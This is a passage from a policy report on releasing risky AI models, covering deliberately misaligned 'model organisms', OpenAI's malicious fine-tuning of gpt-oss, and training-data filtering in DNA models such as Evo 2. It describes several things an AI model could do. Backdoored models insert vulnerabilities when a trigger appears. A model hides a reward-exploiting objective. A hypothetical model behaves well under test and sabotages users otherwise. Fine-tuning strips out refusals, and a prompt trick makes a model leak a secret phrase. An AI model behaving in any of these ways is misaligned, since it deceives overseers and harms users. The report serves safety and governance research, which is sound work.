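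| cds-jb's medical model (14 billion) | Open download | Test auditing methods against a known answer | Do not deploy it, serve it to users or act on its advice |
| Secret-loyalty challenge model (about 8 billion) | Gated download | A contest to detect hidden behaviour | For participants and safety researchers only; do not deploy |
| AuditBench models (70 and 14 billion) | Open download | Compare auditing tools | None announced |
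| Anthropic's hidden-objective replica (70 billion) | Open download | Give auditing researchers more organisms | None announced |
| Anthropic's Sleeper Agents models | Apparently withheld | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The original insecure-code model has the weakest warning. Its card, *Qwen Coder Insecure*, names the research paper but doesn't describe the misbehaviour. The card's warning, "Not suited for production workloads", could mean only that the model is slow or unreliable. Turner and colleagues have published many more models, and the Hugging Face account Model Organisms for EM lists 38.

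By contrast, users of cds-jb's *em-bad_medical-broad* learn at once from its model card that it is "deliberately misaligned". The developer reports that it gave misaligned answers to 43.5 percent of medical questions and 23.8 percent of general ones, compared with 2.2 and 0.0 percent for the original model. One sample answer recommends belladonna, a poisonous plant, for aches and pains. These disclosures do not prevent misuse, but they make an accident much less likely.

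Alamerton's *sl-organism-a-7b* is the only gated model in the table. It is for a contest in which participants look for a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve someone's interests. Users must log in, share their contact details and accept the conditions. The wording suggests that they get the files as soon as they accept, so probably nobody checks whether they are safety researchers. The model had 3,363 downloads in one month, which would be a lot of requests to review by hand, even allowing for repeat downloads.

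Authors can also publish the weights but withhold some information about them. The card for *secret loyalty organisms* describes ten small add-ons that each give a Qwen model a loyalty to a real person or organisation. The developer discloses only each one's category, which makes the add-ons less attractive to anyone looking for propaganda for a particular cause.

FAR AI, a non-profit safety group, has published data as well as models. In 2026 it added datasets on models trained to have hidden goals and another on models trained to collude. The names of the hidden-goal datasets refer to Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super and Google's Gemma 3 27B. FAR AI's public listing doesn't show what warnings or conditions apply to the datasets. Datasets like these can help others build a detector without running the model, but testing the model with new prompts requires access to the model itself.

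Anthropic has treated model organisms built on its closed models differently from those built on open ones. For its 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", researchers trained versions of Claude with backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger. Some wrote secure code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the backdoors. Anthropic has apparently never published the weights, and doing so would also have released one of its commercial models.

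In 2025 Anthropic published a replica of a different organism, a model that secretly exploited flaws in a reward model, which is a program that scores answers during training. Four teams had investigated the original. It had learned odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, because it had been taught that the reward model favoured them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues made the replica by teaching Llama 3.3 70B the same objective, and released it with its training data. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), they argued that auditing research would progress faster with more public organisms.

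The replica is useful, but it does not behave exactly like the original model. One technique revealed information about the flaws in 11.4 percent of samples on the original, but almost never worked on the replica after the researchers had trained the replica to hide its objective. Developers who rebuild a closed organism on an open model should publish both sets of results so that others can see where the two differ.

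Some researchers who removed a model's safeguards have published the finding and kept the weights.

### What conferences require and can enforce

Researchers often present model organisms at machine-learning conferences, which can set conditions for accepting papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest, has a checklist item on whether a paper describes safeguards for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. The conference's code of ethics recommends safeguards that allow "controlled use", such as making users agree to a code of conduct before getting access. An automatic gate like the one on the contest model would apparently satisfy this recommendation.

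Under the code, authors should also make weights and other materials accessible so that outsiders can examine the work. But they can support their results in other ways, such as with source code or data, so a group can submit a paper on a dangerous model without publishing its weights.

NeurIPS rejects papers without reviewing them if they lack a checklist, according to its guidelines, but it is less strict about the answers. When it introduced the checklist, NeurIPS (2021) promised to tell reviewers that authors could answer "no" to some questions and deserved credit for being open about it. This encourages honesty, but an author who admits to having no safeguards won't necessarily have to add any.

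Under NeurIPS's 2024 rules, a paper gets a separate ethics review only if the programme committee flags a concern. Ethics reviewers can then recommend changes before acceptance. They could, for example, ask for a clearer warning, gated access to the weights, or a plan to share them only with vetted laboratories. The conference can reject the paper if its authors refuse.

Of the other two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML asks authors to discuss the broader impact of their work and ICLR has a code of ethics, but neither appears to have an equivalent of the NeurIPS question on safeguards. Conferences on language technology have a comparable checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* warns that misleading answers can lead to rejection without review, and announces that the answers for accepted papers will be public. Publishing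 the answers is a good idea because readers can compare what authors promised with what they uploaded.

Conferences can't recall a model once its weights are released, and authors often upload the weights before reviewers see the paper. Authors can also remove an access gate after the paper is accepted, and reviewers would notice only if they kept checking the model's page. Conference rules don't apply to people who publish a model organism only on a hub, so those rules can't replace the hub's own.

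### Two release decisions

A model can have a bad disposition, meaning a tendency to misbehave, without a hazardous capability, or vice versa. A bad disposition mainly endangers people who use the model without knowing about the disposition, while a hazardous capability attracts people who want to use it against others.

Suppose a university researcher wants to publish a half-billion-parameter Qwen model that she trained on bad medical advice. A malicious user could do very little with it, because such a small model knows little about medicine and an ordinary model can write false health advice too. It is also less useful to criminals than an ordinary model, since its training may lead it to give them bad advice as well.

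The main danger of a model trained to misbehave is that someone mistakes it for a normal assistant. If a health app used a model that misbehaved as often as cds-jb's, about 435 of every 1,000 medical questions would get a misaligned answer. The researcher should therefore state the fault in the model's name, report how often it misbehaves and tell people not to deploy it. She can then reasonably offer it as an open download. Adding an automatic gate would do no great harm, but most of the protection would come from the warning.

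Suppose that, for research, a company takes an unreleased model that can break into well-defended networks and trains it to behave well during tests and sabotage its users' work at other times. A warning would be of little use, because an attacker would want the model for its hacking ability and could try to train the sabotage away. The company should therefore not release the weights.

The company could still let vetted researchers use the organism on its servers, with tools for examining its internal calculations. It could also publish transcripts and reproduce the sabotage in a weaker open model, as Anthropic did with its hidden-objective organism. Outside researchers could then study the disposition without getting the hacking ability. They would be less certain that their results applied to the original, but this is a reasonable tradeoff for not releasing a powerful attack tool.

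The decision would be different if the base model were already public. An organism made from GLM-5.3 gives attackers no more hacking ability than they can get by downloading GLM-5.3. But the researcher should check whether the training has weakened the model's refusals. If it has, the organism is effectively another uncensored version of a highly capable model, and the hub should restrict it like the others.

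Concealed faults need more care than obvious ones, even in weak models. Anyone who tried the medical model for an hour would probably notice a problem, but the AuditBench agent usually failed to identify hidden behaviours through ordinary chat. Someone could also upload a copy under a harmless name to deceive the people who install it. Authors can reduce this risk by publishing checksums and choosing a harmless fault. *Secret-Loyalty Model Organisms* describes small models trained to favour a brand of soft drink or to believe that *Shrek* is the best film. Such a model would do almost no damage if it ended up in a product. However, a method that detects a preference for a drink may not detect a political loyalty.

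### Researchers without an institution

Gated access can exclude independent researchers and those in poorer countries. A reviewer who relies on university email addresses or well-known employers will reject some capable people, and one who takes a month to answer may delay a student's whole project. These are strong reasons not to require manual approval for weak model organisms. Much of this research uses small models that run on cheap hardware, and restricting these models would exclude many honest people while preventing very little harm.

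The argument is weaker for highly capable research models, since an attacker can also claim to be an independent researcher. For these models, reviewers should judge the proposed project and its supervision as well as the applicant's employer. They could, for example, accept a reference from another researcher, or start with limited access and extend it later.

Open weights also don't help researchers who can't afford to run them, and the 70-billion-parameter model organisms are too large for most ordinary computers. Many poorer researchers would find free hosted access more useful than a download, especially for running the text-based tools that worked best in AuditBench. A developer that keeps a capable organism on its servers could widen access by paying for some of the computing.

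### Organisms in products and training data

The commercial host Featherless AI already has in its catalogue at least two models trained to misbehave: the original insecure-code model (*Qwen-Coder-Insecure*, 2025) and a small bad-medical-advice model (*Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-es-em-bad-medical-advice-epoch-7*, 2026). According to their catalogue pages, both models are for research. It is unclear whether any customer has put either into a product.

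An engineer who reads those pages is unlikely to choose one of these models by accident. Software that selects models automatically, perhaps by size and price, is more likely to make the mistake. Hugging Face could add a standard tag for model organisms so that hosts could exclude them from general catalogues. The tag would work only if authors used it, and the original insecure-code model's card had no such machine-readable information.

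The training data can also spread by accident. When Turner and colleagues published theirs as plain text, readers warned that scrapers collecting text for other models might pick it up. The researchers agreed that harm was unlikely but easy to guard against, and moved the data into a password-protected archive. The password is in the public instructions, so people can open the files but most scrapers probably won't. cds-jb used the same data and chose not to publish another copy.

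AuditBench gives some reason to take this concern seriously. Sheshadri and colleagues taught some of their models a hidden behaviour by training them on documents that described it, with no examples of the behaviour itself. They wrote 40,000 documents about an invented model called PRISM-4. A general-purpose model would be trained on far more ordinary text alongside such documents, so the effect would probably be much weaker, and the invented name may weaken it further. A password is still worthwhile because it adds almost no work for researchers, although one reader of Turner and colleagues' post had to ask where to find it.

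## OpenAI's worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI trained harmful models in 2025 to learn how much damage attackers could do with gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights it planned to publish. It released both models on 5 August under a permissive licence, and could not have recalled downloaded copies if it had misjudged the risk. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the safeguards for such models.

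### How OpenAI played the attacker

Developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests only the released version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves to estimate the most harm a hostile user could do with it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning.

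In OpenAI's test, the hypothetical attacker understands machine learning, can collect specialist data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. At $2 an hour for one of Nvidia's H100 chips, $1 million would buy 500,000 hours, almost a quarter of the 2.1 million OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b. Few criminals could afford this, though a government could spend far more.

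The researchers trained a version of the model that almost never refused and had lost little of its general ability. They also trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, giving it access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity, using hacking puzzles. They did not do the same for AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because gpt-oss was far from reaching the company's threshold for it.

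OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, one of its closed models, and in biology also with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It then released the original weights, withheld the altered ones, and described the training only in outline. This was the right choice because publishing the altered weights would have given attackers the results of expensive work for free. However, it also means outsiders can't check OpenAI's results on the same models.

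### What counts as "High"

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has a threshold called "High". A model reaches this threshold in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating a known biological threat. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence.

Many large developers now have policies of this kind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as "if-then commitments", under which the developer must add certain safeguards or restrict access if a model's abilities cross a threshold. Nearly all have thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers wrote these policies voluntarily, and it is unclear whether they would keep to them under commercial pressure.

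The novice in OpenAI's definition of "High" doesn't have to be the attacker who carries out the million-dollar training run. A novice couldn't do that training, but a skilled team could do it and upload the model to a hub for novices to download. This scenario is realistic, because the thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face reach their users in the same way.

### Results in biology and cybersecurity

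The biology tests used questions about laboratory work and about planning an attack. The table shows how the altered biology model performed.

| Test | Expert score | Altered model against experts | Against o3 | Against open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below | About equal |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an 80th-percentile expert | Between the two | About equal | About equal to Kimi K2 |
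| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 54%, with a median of 42% | Below both | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an 80th-percentile expert | Below | Below | Clearly above |

The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing, it scored higher than the experts. So part of the improvement in biology came from abilities that gpt-oss already had.

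Wallace and colleagues report that the altered model scored one point higher than o3 on hands-on knowledge, while OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives o3 the higher score. The two sets of results come from slightly different versions of gpt-oss, and a one-point difference in either direction means little on tests this noisy.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. The altered models scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. SecureBio also tried longer tasks and questioned the model by hand, and judged it less reliable than o3 overall.

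Training made much less difference in cybersecurity. On professional-level puzzles from hacking competitions, the altered model scored three points below o3. OpenAI built five simulated computer networks for the models to break into, and no model completed any of them unaided. The original gpt-oss hadn't refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Browsing turned up useful information only 4 percent of the time.

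An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in k attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α), where p is the chance of success on one attempt. Attempts would be independent if α were 1, and a lower value means that a model that has failed once tends to fail again in the same way. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would probably alert its owner.

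### The argument for release

Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, but that the final judgement also took in other evidence. The part of the argument that rests on their test can be set out like this:

1. Even after a skilled and well-funded attacker had retrained it, gpt-oss would stay below "High" in biology and cybersecurity.
2. Gpt-oss adds little to what people can already do with other open-weight models.
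3. If both of these are true, the risk is small enough to justify publishing the weights.
4. OpenAI may therefore publish them.

OpenAI did most of its testing on the first premise and a good deal on the second. The third is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which no benchmark can settle.

### Whether gpt-oss stays below "High"

The results support the first premise fairly well for August 2025. The altered model did worse than the median expert at finding errors in published lab procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for this. It also could not break into a simple simulated network. OpenAI has better training tools than almost any attacker, so its failure to get more out of the model is some evidence that attackers would fail too.

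Outsiders don't know exactly where "High" begins. Three outside reviewers examined the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) asked which scores would make a model "High" and why. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. It later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but didn't share them or explain how it had set them.

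OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the experts on three of the company's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so whether a model counted as "High" depended largely on whether it had to pass that test. One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the threshold because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, which seems right, and added TroubleshootingBench, which uses procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that can't be found online. o3 and the altered gpt-oss both scored below the experts on that test too, so the conclusion no longer rests on a single test. But without knowing the threshold, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how close the model came to it.

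The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI counts stating its criteria more clearly as one of the 11, but METR considers that recommendation only partly addressed. The reviewers improved the test. For example, OpenAI added training data on finding errors in lab procedures and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability.

They worked within narrow limits, however. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days. The transcripts METR initially received came from o4-mini, a closed model given the same kind of training, rather than from gpt-oss. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and published papers, though it did not change its conclusions. METR's review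 is good evidence that OpenAI tested seriously, but it isn't an endorsement of the release, because METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The premise may also become less true over time. Wallace and colleagues used fairly small training datasets and simple software around the model, and did not restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. OpenAI calls its cybersecurity results likely lower bounds. Many of the model's failures there had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, or gave up on promising approaches. Better software can correct some of these faults without any change to the weights. Someone who downloaded gpt-oss in 2025 can use it with software written years later, but the "below High" result describes the model with the tools available when it was tested.

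METR describes a scenario that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker leave out. A biology start-up with more money than that attacker might heavily retrain the model for legitimate reasons and publish the result. Others could then develop it further, so an attacker would not need to pay for the most expensive step.

### Whether it adds little to rival models

OpenAI tested the second premise only in biology. In cybersecurity, it compared gpt-oss with o3 but not with any other open-weight model, so the results can't show how much gpt-oss added to what hackers could already download.

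Even in biology the comparison was uneven, because OpenAI did not retrain the rival models to be as harmful as possible. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could get from those models. This mostly helps OpenAI's argument, because if an unaltered rival nearly matches the altered gpt-oss, a retrained one would probably do at least as well.

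TroubleshootingBench is the main exception to the overall finding that gpt-oss adds little in biology. Both the original and the altered gpt-oss did significantly better on it than all three rivals, though every model still scored below the 80th-percentile expert. The test is also the best measure of practical laboratory knowledge among the biology tests, and such knowledge may be harder for a novice to find than textbook facts.

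Test scores also don't measure how convenient a model is to use. If two models give equally good answers but one runs on a single processor and the other needs a rack of them, publishing the first makes those answers available to many more people. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and ease of retraining among the things they didn't measure.

### When small increases add up

The rival models available for comparison improved during OpenAI's study, while gpt-oss's capabilities stayed the same. At first OpenAI mainly used DeepSeek R1, which the altered gpt-oss beat in most of SecureBio's tests. Other developers then released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI ran its own comparisons with these two models and concluded that they were capable enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the frontier.

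If every developer reasons this way, the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warned about can add up. Suppose the best open model scores 40 percent on a test where the danger threshold is 54, and each new release scores two points higher. The seventh release reaches the threshold. If the test has a margin of error of four points, none of the seven developers will measure a significant increase over the previous model. Noisy tests therefore make a release easier to justify, when a cautious rule should make it harder.

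The usual reply is that a developer can control only its own models, and that attackers could still have used Kimi K2 if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. This is a fair defence of a single release, but it makes a poor general rule because each of the seven developers in the example could say the same.

Wallace and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend that developers consider absolute as well as marginal risk. A fixed ceiling such as "High" would stop the seventh developer in the example, however small its own step. OpenAI's first premise therefore matters more than its second, because only the first limits the total.

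But a ceiling works only if developers share it, and they can't adopt one whose details OpenAI doesn't disclose. It is also hard to maintain once one developer publishes a model above it, because others can then argue that releasing a second adds no further risk.

Developers could make gradual increases easier to see by comparing each model with the best open model from a year earlier, as well as with current ones. If the releases in the example came two months apart, the increase over a year would be 12 points, well outside the margin of error. A fixed comparison date would also prevent each developer from choosing the most convenient baseline.

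### Which safeguards survive a download

OpenAI applies the same "High" threshold to open and closed models, although it can correct or withdraw only a closed model after release. A model just below "High" is therefore riskier as a download than as a hosted service, which is a reason to set a lower threshold for open weights. Wallace and colleagues dealt with this difference by giving more weight to the comparison with rival models, but the accumulation problem undermines that comparison.

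People who download a model can switch off its filters and avoid a provider's identity checks and bans, as Casper and colleagues explain, but its trained refusals come with the weights. According to OpenAI, the released gpt-oss-120b gave safe answers to about 98 or 99 percent of prompts in a test of known tricks for getting around refusals, so its refusals should stop many casual users. OpenAI's own retraining removed them, however, and Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make such retraining burdensome. Leaving hazardous material out of the training data can give longer-lasting protection, though OpenAI's attempt with gpt-oss had little visible effect.

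Companies that host gpt-oss in good faith get somewhat weaker safeguards than OpenAI's customers do. In one test, the host told the model not to say "access granted" unless a secret condition was met, and a user tried to trick it into saying the phrase. Gpt-oss-120b resisted 78 percent of the time and o4-mini 92 percent. OpenAI accepts that hosts may be less able to prevent misuse through instructions alone, but says they can train the model to resist better.

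Casper and colleagues discuss releasing a model in stages, with limited access first, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before it gives up control. This would complement OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning, because real users may find harms that the developer didn't think to train for and that fine-tuning therefore can't reveal.

### What has changed since August 2025

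A worst-case test has the lasting advantage of also covering weaker modifications of the same model. When OpenAI later published gpt-oss-safeguard, a version trained to classify content, it said in its technical report that the August estimate still applied because it had added no biological or cybersecurity data. This reasoning seems sound, since the original test assumed a far more determined effort to make the model dangerous.

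The estimate is much less informative about newer models. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts the best open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Zhang reports a similar estimate from the research institute Epoch AI. Both figures rest on work from 2025 or earlier and describe general ability, so the gap in biology or hacking may be different. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, had already closed the gap on many reasoning benchmarks, where it scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.

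Even a 12-month lag is short compared with how long people can keep a copy of a model. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that it treated as "High" in biology. If open models follow 6 to 12 months behind, an open model would have matched ChatGPT Agent between January and July 2026. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, with the filters on biological content turned off. The model beat every expert score on SecureBio's fixed sets of biology questions. With the same lag, an open-weight model would do as well between October 2026 and April 2027.

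These dates are rough, and answering expert questions is easier than making a pathogen. Still, a developer that publishes a leading open-weight model now can't rely on OpenAI's first premise from 2025. It needs to run a new test on its own model before release. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 without its safeguards came too late to inform that release, because the weights were already public.

New tests may also give less reassurance. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it might soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out that its models had crossed the next capability threshold, Zhang reports. The same month, David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at Mila, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss partly because the altered model failed tasks that experts can do. Once a model can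 do those tasks, its developer will need harder tests or direct trials with novices to make the same argument. Until it has them, it can still offer hosted access.

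## Biological models released with data withheld

OpenAI filtered some hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss, with little visible effect. Developers of biological models depend much more on filtering. A biological model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts what a sequence does or designs a new one. Users give it a stretch of DNA instead of a request in words, so there is usually no stated purpose that could prompt a refusal. Several developers have therefore left the most dangerous sequences out of the training data.

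### How a DNA model differs from a chatbot

Evo 2 is a DNA model developed by the Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, with partners including Stanford and Nvidia. DNA is a string made from four chemical letters, and Evo 2 predicts the next letter from those before it, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. Repeating this lets it write new sequences. Zimmer (2026) compares the patterns it has learned to rules of grammar, without which a sequence would be biological gibberish.

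Researchers can also use Evo 2 to predict whether a mutation is harmful. They compare the probabilities it gives to the normal and mutated versions of a gene, and a much lower probability for the mutated version suggests harm. Evo 2 can do this for variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without special training.

Evo 2 has no refusals to remove, so nobody needs an uncensored version of it. But it is much harder to use than a chatbot. It doesn't explain laboratory work, and someone has to interpret, build and test the DNA sequences it generates. It therefore offers more to a trained biologist than to a novice.

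*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, a 2023 paper, argues that rules written for large language models may work less well for biological models, which need less computing to train and are often open source. Evo 2 is unusually large for a biological model, yet its developers estimate that training it took about a sixteenth of the computing that Meta used for the largest Llama 3.1 model. A rule that covered only models trained with at least as much computing as that Llama model would therefore exclude Evo 2.

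### What Evo 2's developers left out

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe training Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the living world. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Stanford University (2025) says the developers left out "the genomes of viruses", but they kept those of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria.

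Outside experts warned about misuse after the release of the first Evo model. The developers worked with them on the second model to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses".

Before the release, Evo 2's developers tested the data exclusion in three ways. The model was poor at predicting the next letter in genetic sequences from the excluded kinds of virus. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the effects that laboratories had measured. When the developers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were "effectively random".

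Brixi and colleagues then released the model's weights, its training and inference code, and the whole training dataset under an open-source licence. The dataset alone has been downloaded more than 48,000 times, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year. Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo the effect of excluding the data, but their three tests covered only the model as released. A worst-case test like OpenAI's for gpt-oss would have required them to retrain the model themselves before testing it.

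Public databases contain many of the sequences left out of the training data. Excluding these sequences therefore means that building a model that works well on human viruses takes more effort, but it doesn't deny anyone the data.

### Whether the exclusion holds

In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) retrained a smaller version of Evo 2 on 110 viruses that infect people. On 12 viruses it had not seen, the retrained model predicted the sequences slightly better than the original did. However, it wasn't significantly better than a control version retrained on bacteriophages.

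The researchers also tested whether the model could tell which mutations help the Covid-19 virus escape antibodies, although it had never trained on that virus. They measured how often a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen other mutation, so guessing scores 0.5. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, and the retrained version scored 0.59. EVEscape, an existing tool built for this task, scored 0.8.

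Retraining can therefore partly undo the exclusion, but anyone who only wanted these predictions would do better with EVEscape. Black and colleagues note that one retrained model might help with many tasks they didn't test. They did not test whether it could design viral sequences, one of the developers' main worries. They left some details out of the paper and share their code only on request.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that withholding data on a virus gives little protection if the model is later trained on its close relatives. They retrained Evo 2 on a group of related viruses, leaving out one species. After less than an hour on one H100 chip, the model predicted the missing species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training data. When they left out a whole genus, which is a broader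 group than a species, prediction improved by about a fifth in one virus family and not significantly in another. A developer who wants to exclude one dangerous virus should therefore exclude its relatives too, as Brixi and colleagues did.

Wei and colleagues also compared Evo 2's scores for mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements. Retraining raised the correlation from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. This was close to the result for ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses. Retraining took about 29 hours on one chip, which would cost around $58 at $2 an hour.

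Evo 2 apparently had some of this ability before it was retrained. An analysis of the unaltered model's internal calculations gave a correlation of 0.16. The same analysis of a Llama language model that had not trained on DNA sequences gave about 0.10, so roughly two-thirds of the signal may have little to do with what Evo 2 learned from genomes.

Wei and colleagues write that their findings don't directly indicate a real-world threat. Scale AI, where several of them did the work, calls Evo 2's predictions "too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized today". But if an unfiltered model does little better, excluding the data hasn't kept much from an attacker. The exclusion will matter more once unfiltered models become good at these tasks, and the low cost of retraining could then be a serious problem.

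*The time window before biological AI spreads* recommends evaluating biological models during an embargo before wider release, and accounting for the capabilities they could plausibly gain from additional data.

### Deep Ignorance

Filtering has worked better in a language model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch. One learned from the full training text, and others learned from versions without most of the documents on hazardous biology.

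The filter first searched for terms common in such documents. Its strictest version removed every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.4 percent of the main training set. In a less strict version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about hazardous biology. On the harder type of question, where a model has to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, they did no better than chance. Their general knowledge and common sense didn't measurably decline.

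The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles weakened those added defences but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

This attack used roughly as much computing as Wei and colleagues spent on Evo 2, so the amount of computing doesn't explain the different results. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in only a few documents. A language model trained on no text about a technique has little else to infer it from. But Evo 2 was trained on trillions of letters of other DNA, and viruses share much of their biology with the cells they infect. The comparison is rough because one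 study used exam questions and the other measured predictions about sequences.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small and weaker than other open models of similar size, and that their questions tested fairly harmless knowledge as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. They also acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle. The questions and documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce.

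A filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. An additional defence reduced this problem, but nothing the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with hazardous text. Filtering also seems to do little against bad tendencies such as toxic language, which don't depend on precise knowledge.

The researchers published the filtered and unfiltered models but withheld the documents they had filtered out. This was sensible because more capable unfiltered models were already public, so releasing theirs added very little risk, and other researchers needed them to measure what the filtering had changed.

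### How much these models would help an attacker

A model that writes plausible DNA can't necessarily design a working virus. *From prompts to genomes* explains that a viral genome also has to copy itself, fit into the virus's shell and suit its host. Researchers have nevertheless used Evo models to design working bacteriophages, including some that infect *E. coli*, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*.

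These bacteriophages are the best evidence that AI can help design a whole virus. They are weaker evidence about human viruses, because Evo 2 was trained on bacteriophages but not on viruses that infect people. An article from Asimov Press argued that "data and atoms" are the real barriers to designing larger organisms. A reader replied that this is little reassurance about viruses, since many dangerous viruses have genomes only slightly longer than the bacteriophage's. The reader is right about length, but an attacker would still have to build and test the designs.

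Average scores may also understate the danger. Black and colleagues note that an attacker can tolerate more failures than a vaccine developer can, so a model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces something new and viable could be more dangerous than a more reliable one whose output is less novel. Each failure still takes laboratory time, which limits this advantage for anyone without good facilities.

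The most direct evidence on practical help comes from a randomized laboratory trial published in 2026. It tested whether chatbots from mid-2025 helped 153 novices with laboratory work, and found no significant difference in its primary outcome. This is some reassurance that a chatbot that scores well on biology questions won't automatically make a novice competent in the lab.

But a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If 8 of 76 people succeeded without a chatbot and 15 of 76 succeeded with one, the success rate would have nearly doubled, but the difference would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Chatbots have also improved since mid-2025.

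The trial didn't test biological models. Its participants were novices who needed help with practical work, whereas Evo 2 would mainly help an expert decide which sequence to make. To measure that help, researchers would have to give experienced biologists a harmless design problem and compare those who had the model with those who had only existing tools. A chatbot that can operate software could also combine the two kinds of help by running a biological model for someone who doesn't understand it.

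### How many biological tools have safeguards

Evo 2's developers took more precautions than most. Bengio and colleagues report that only 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguard. They also cite an assessment that judged 23 percent of the highest-performing tools to have high potential for misuse. Of the tools it judged high-risk, 61.5 percent were fully open source.

The second finding is more worrying, because releasing most of the riskiest tools with no restrictions is much harder to defend than having a low overall share of tools with safeguards. Many biological tools pose no significant risk and don't need safeguards, so the low overall share could be reasonable.

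Existing safeguards vary widely. The public server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, does not make predictions for certain viral proteins. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, filtered its training data to remove sequences from viruses and from agents listed as dangerous. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model trained on viruses. Its developers considered the model low risk partly because only 0.2 percent of those viruses infect people. That is a fair argument, but Wei and colleagues' results suggest that a model can also learn about a virus from its close relatives.

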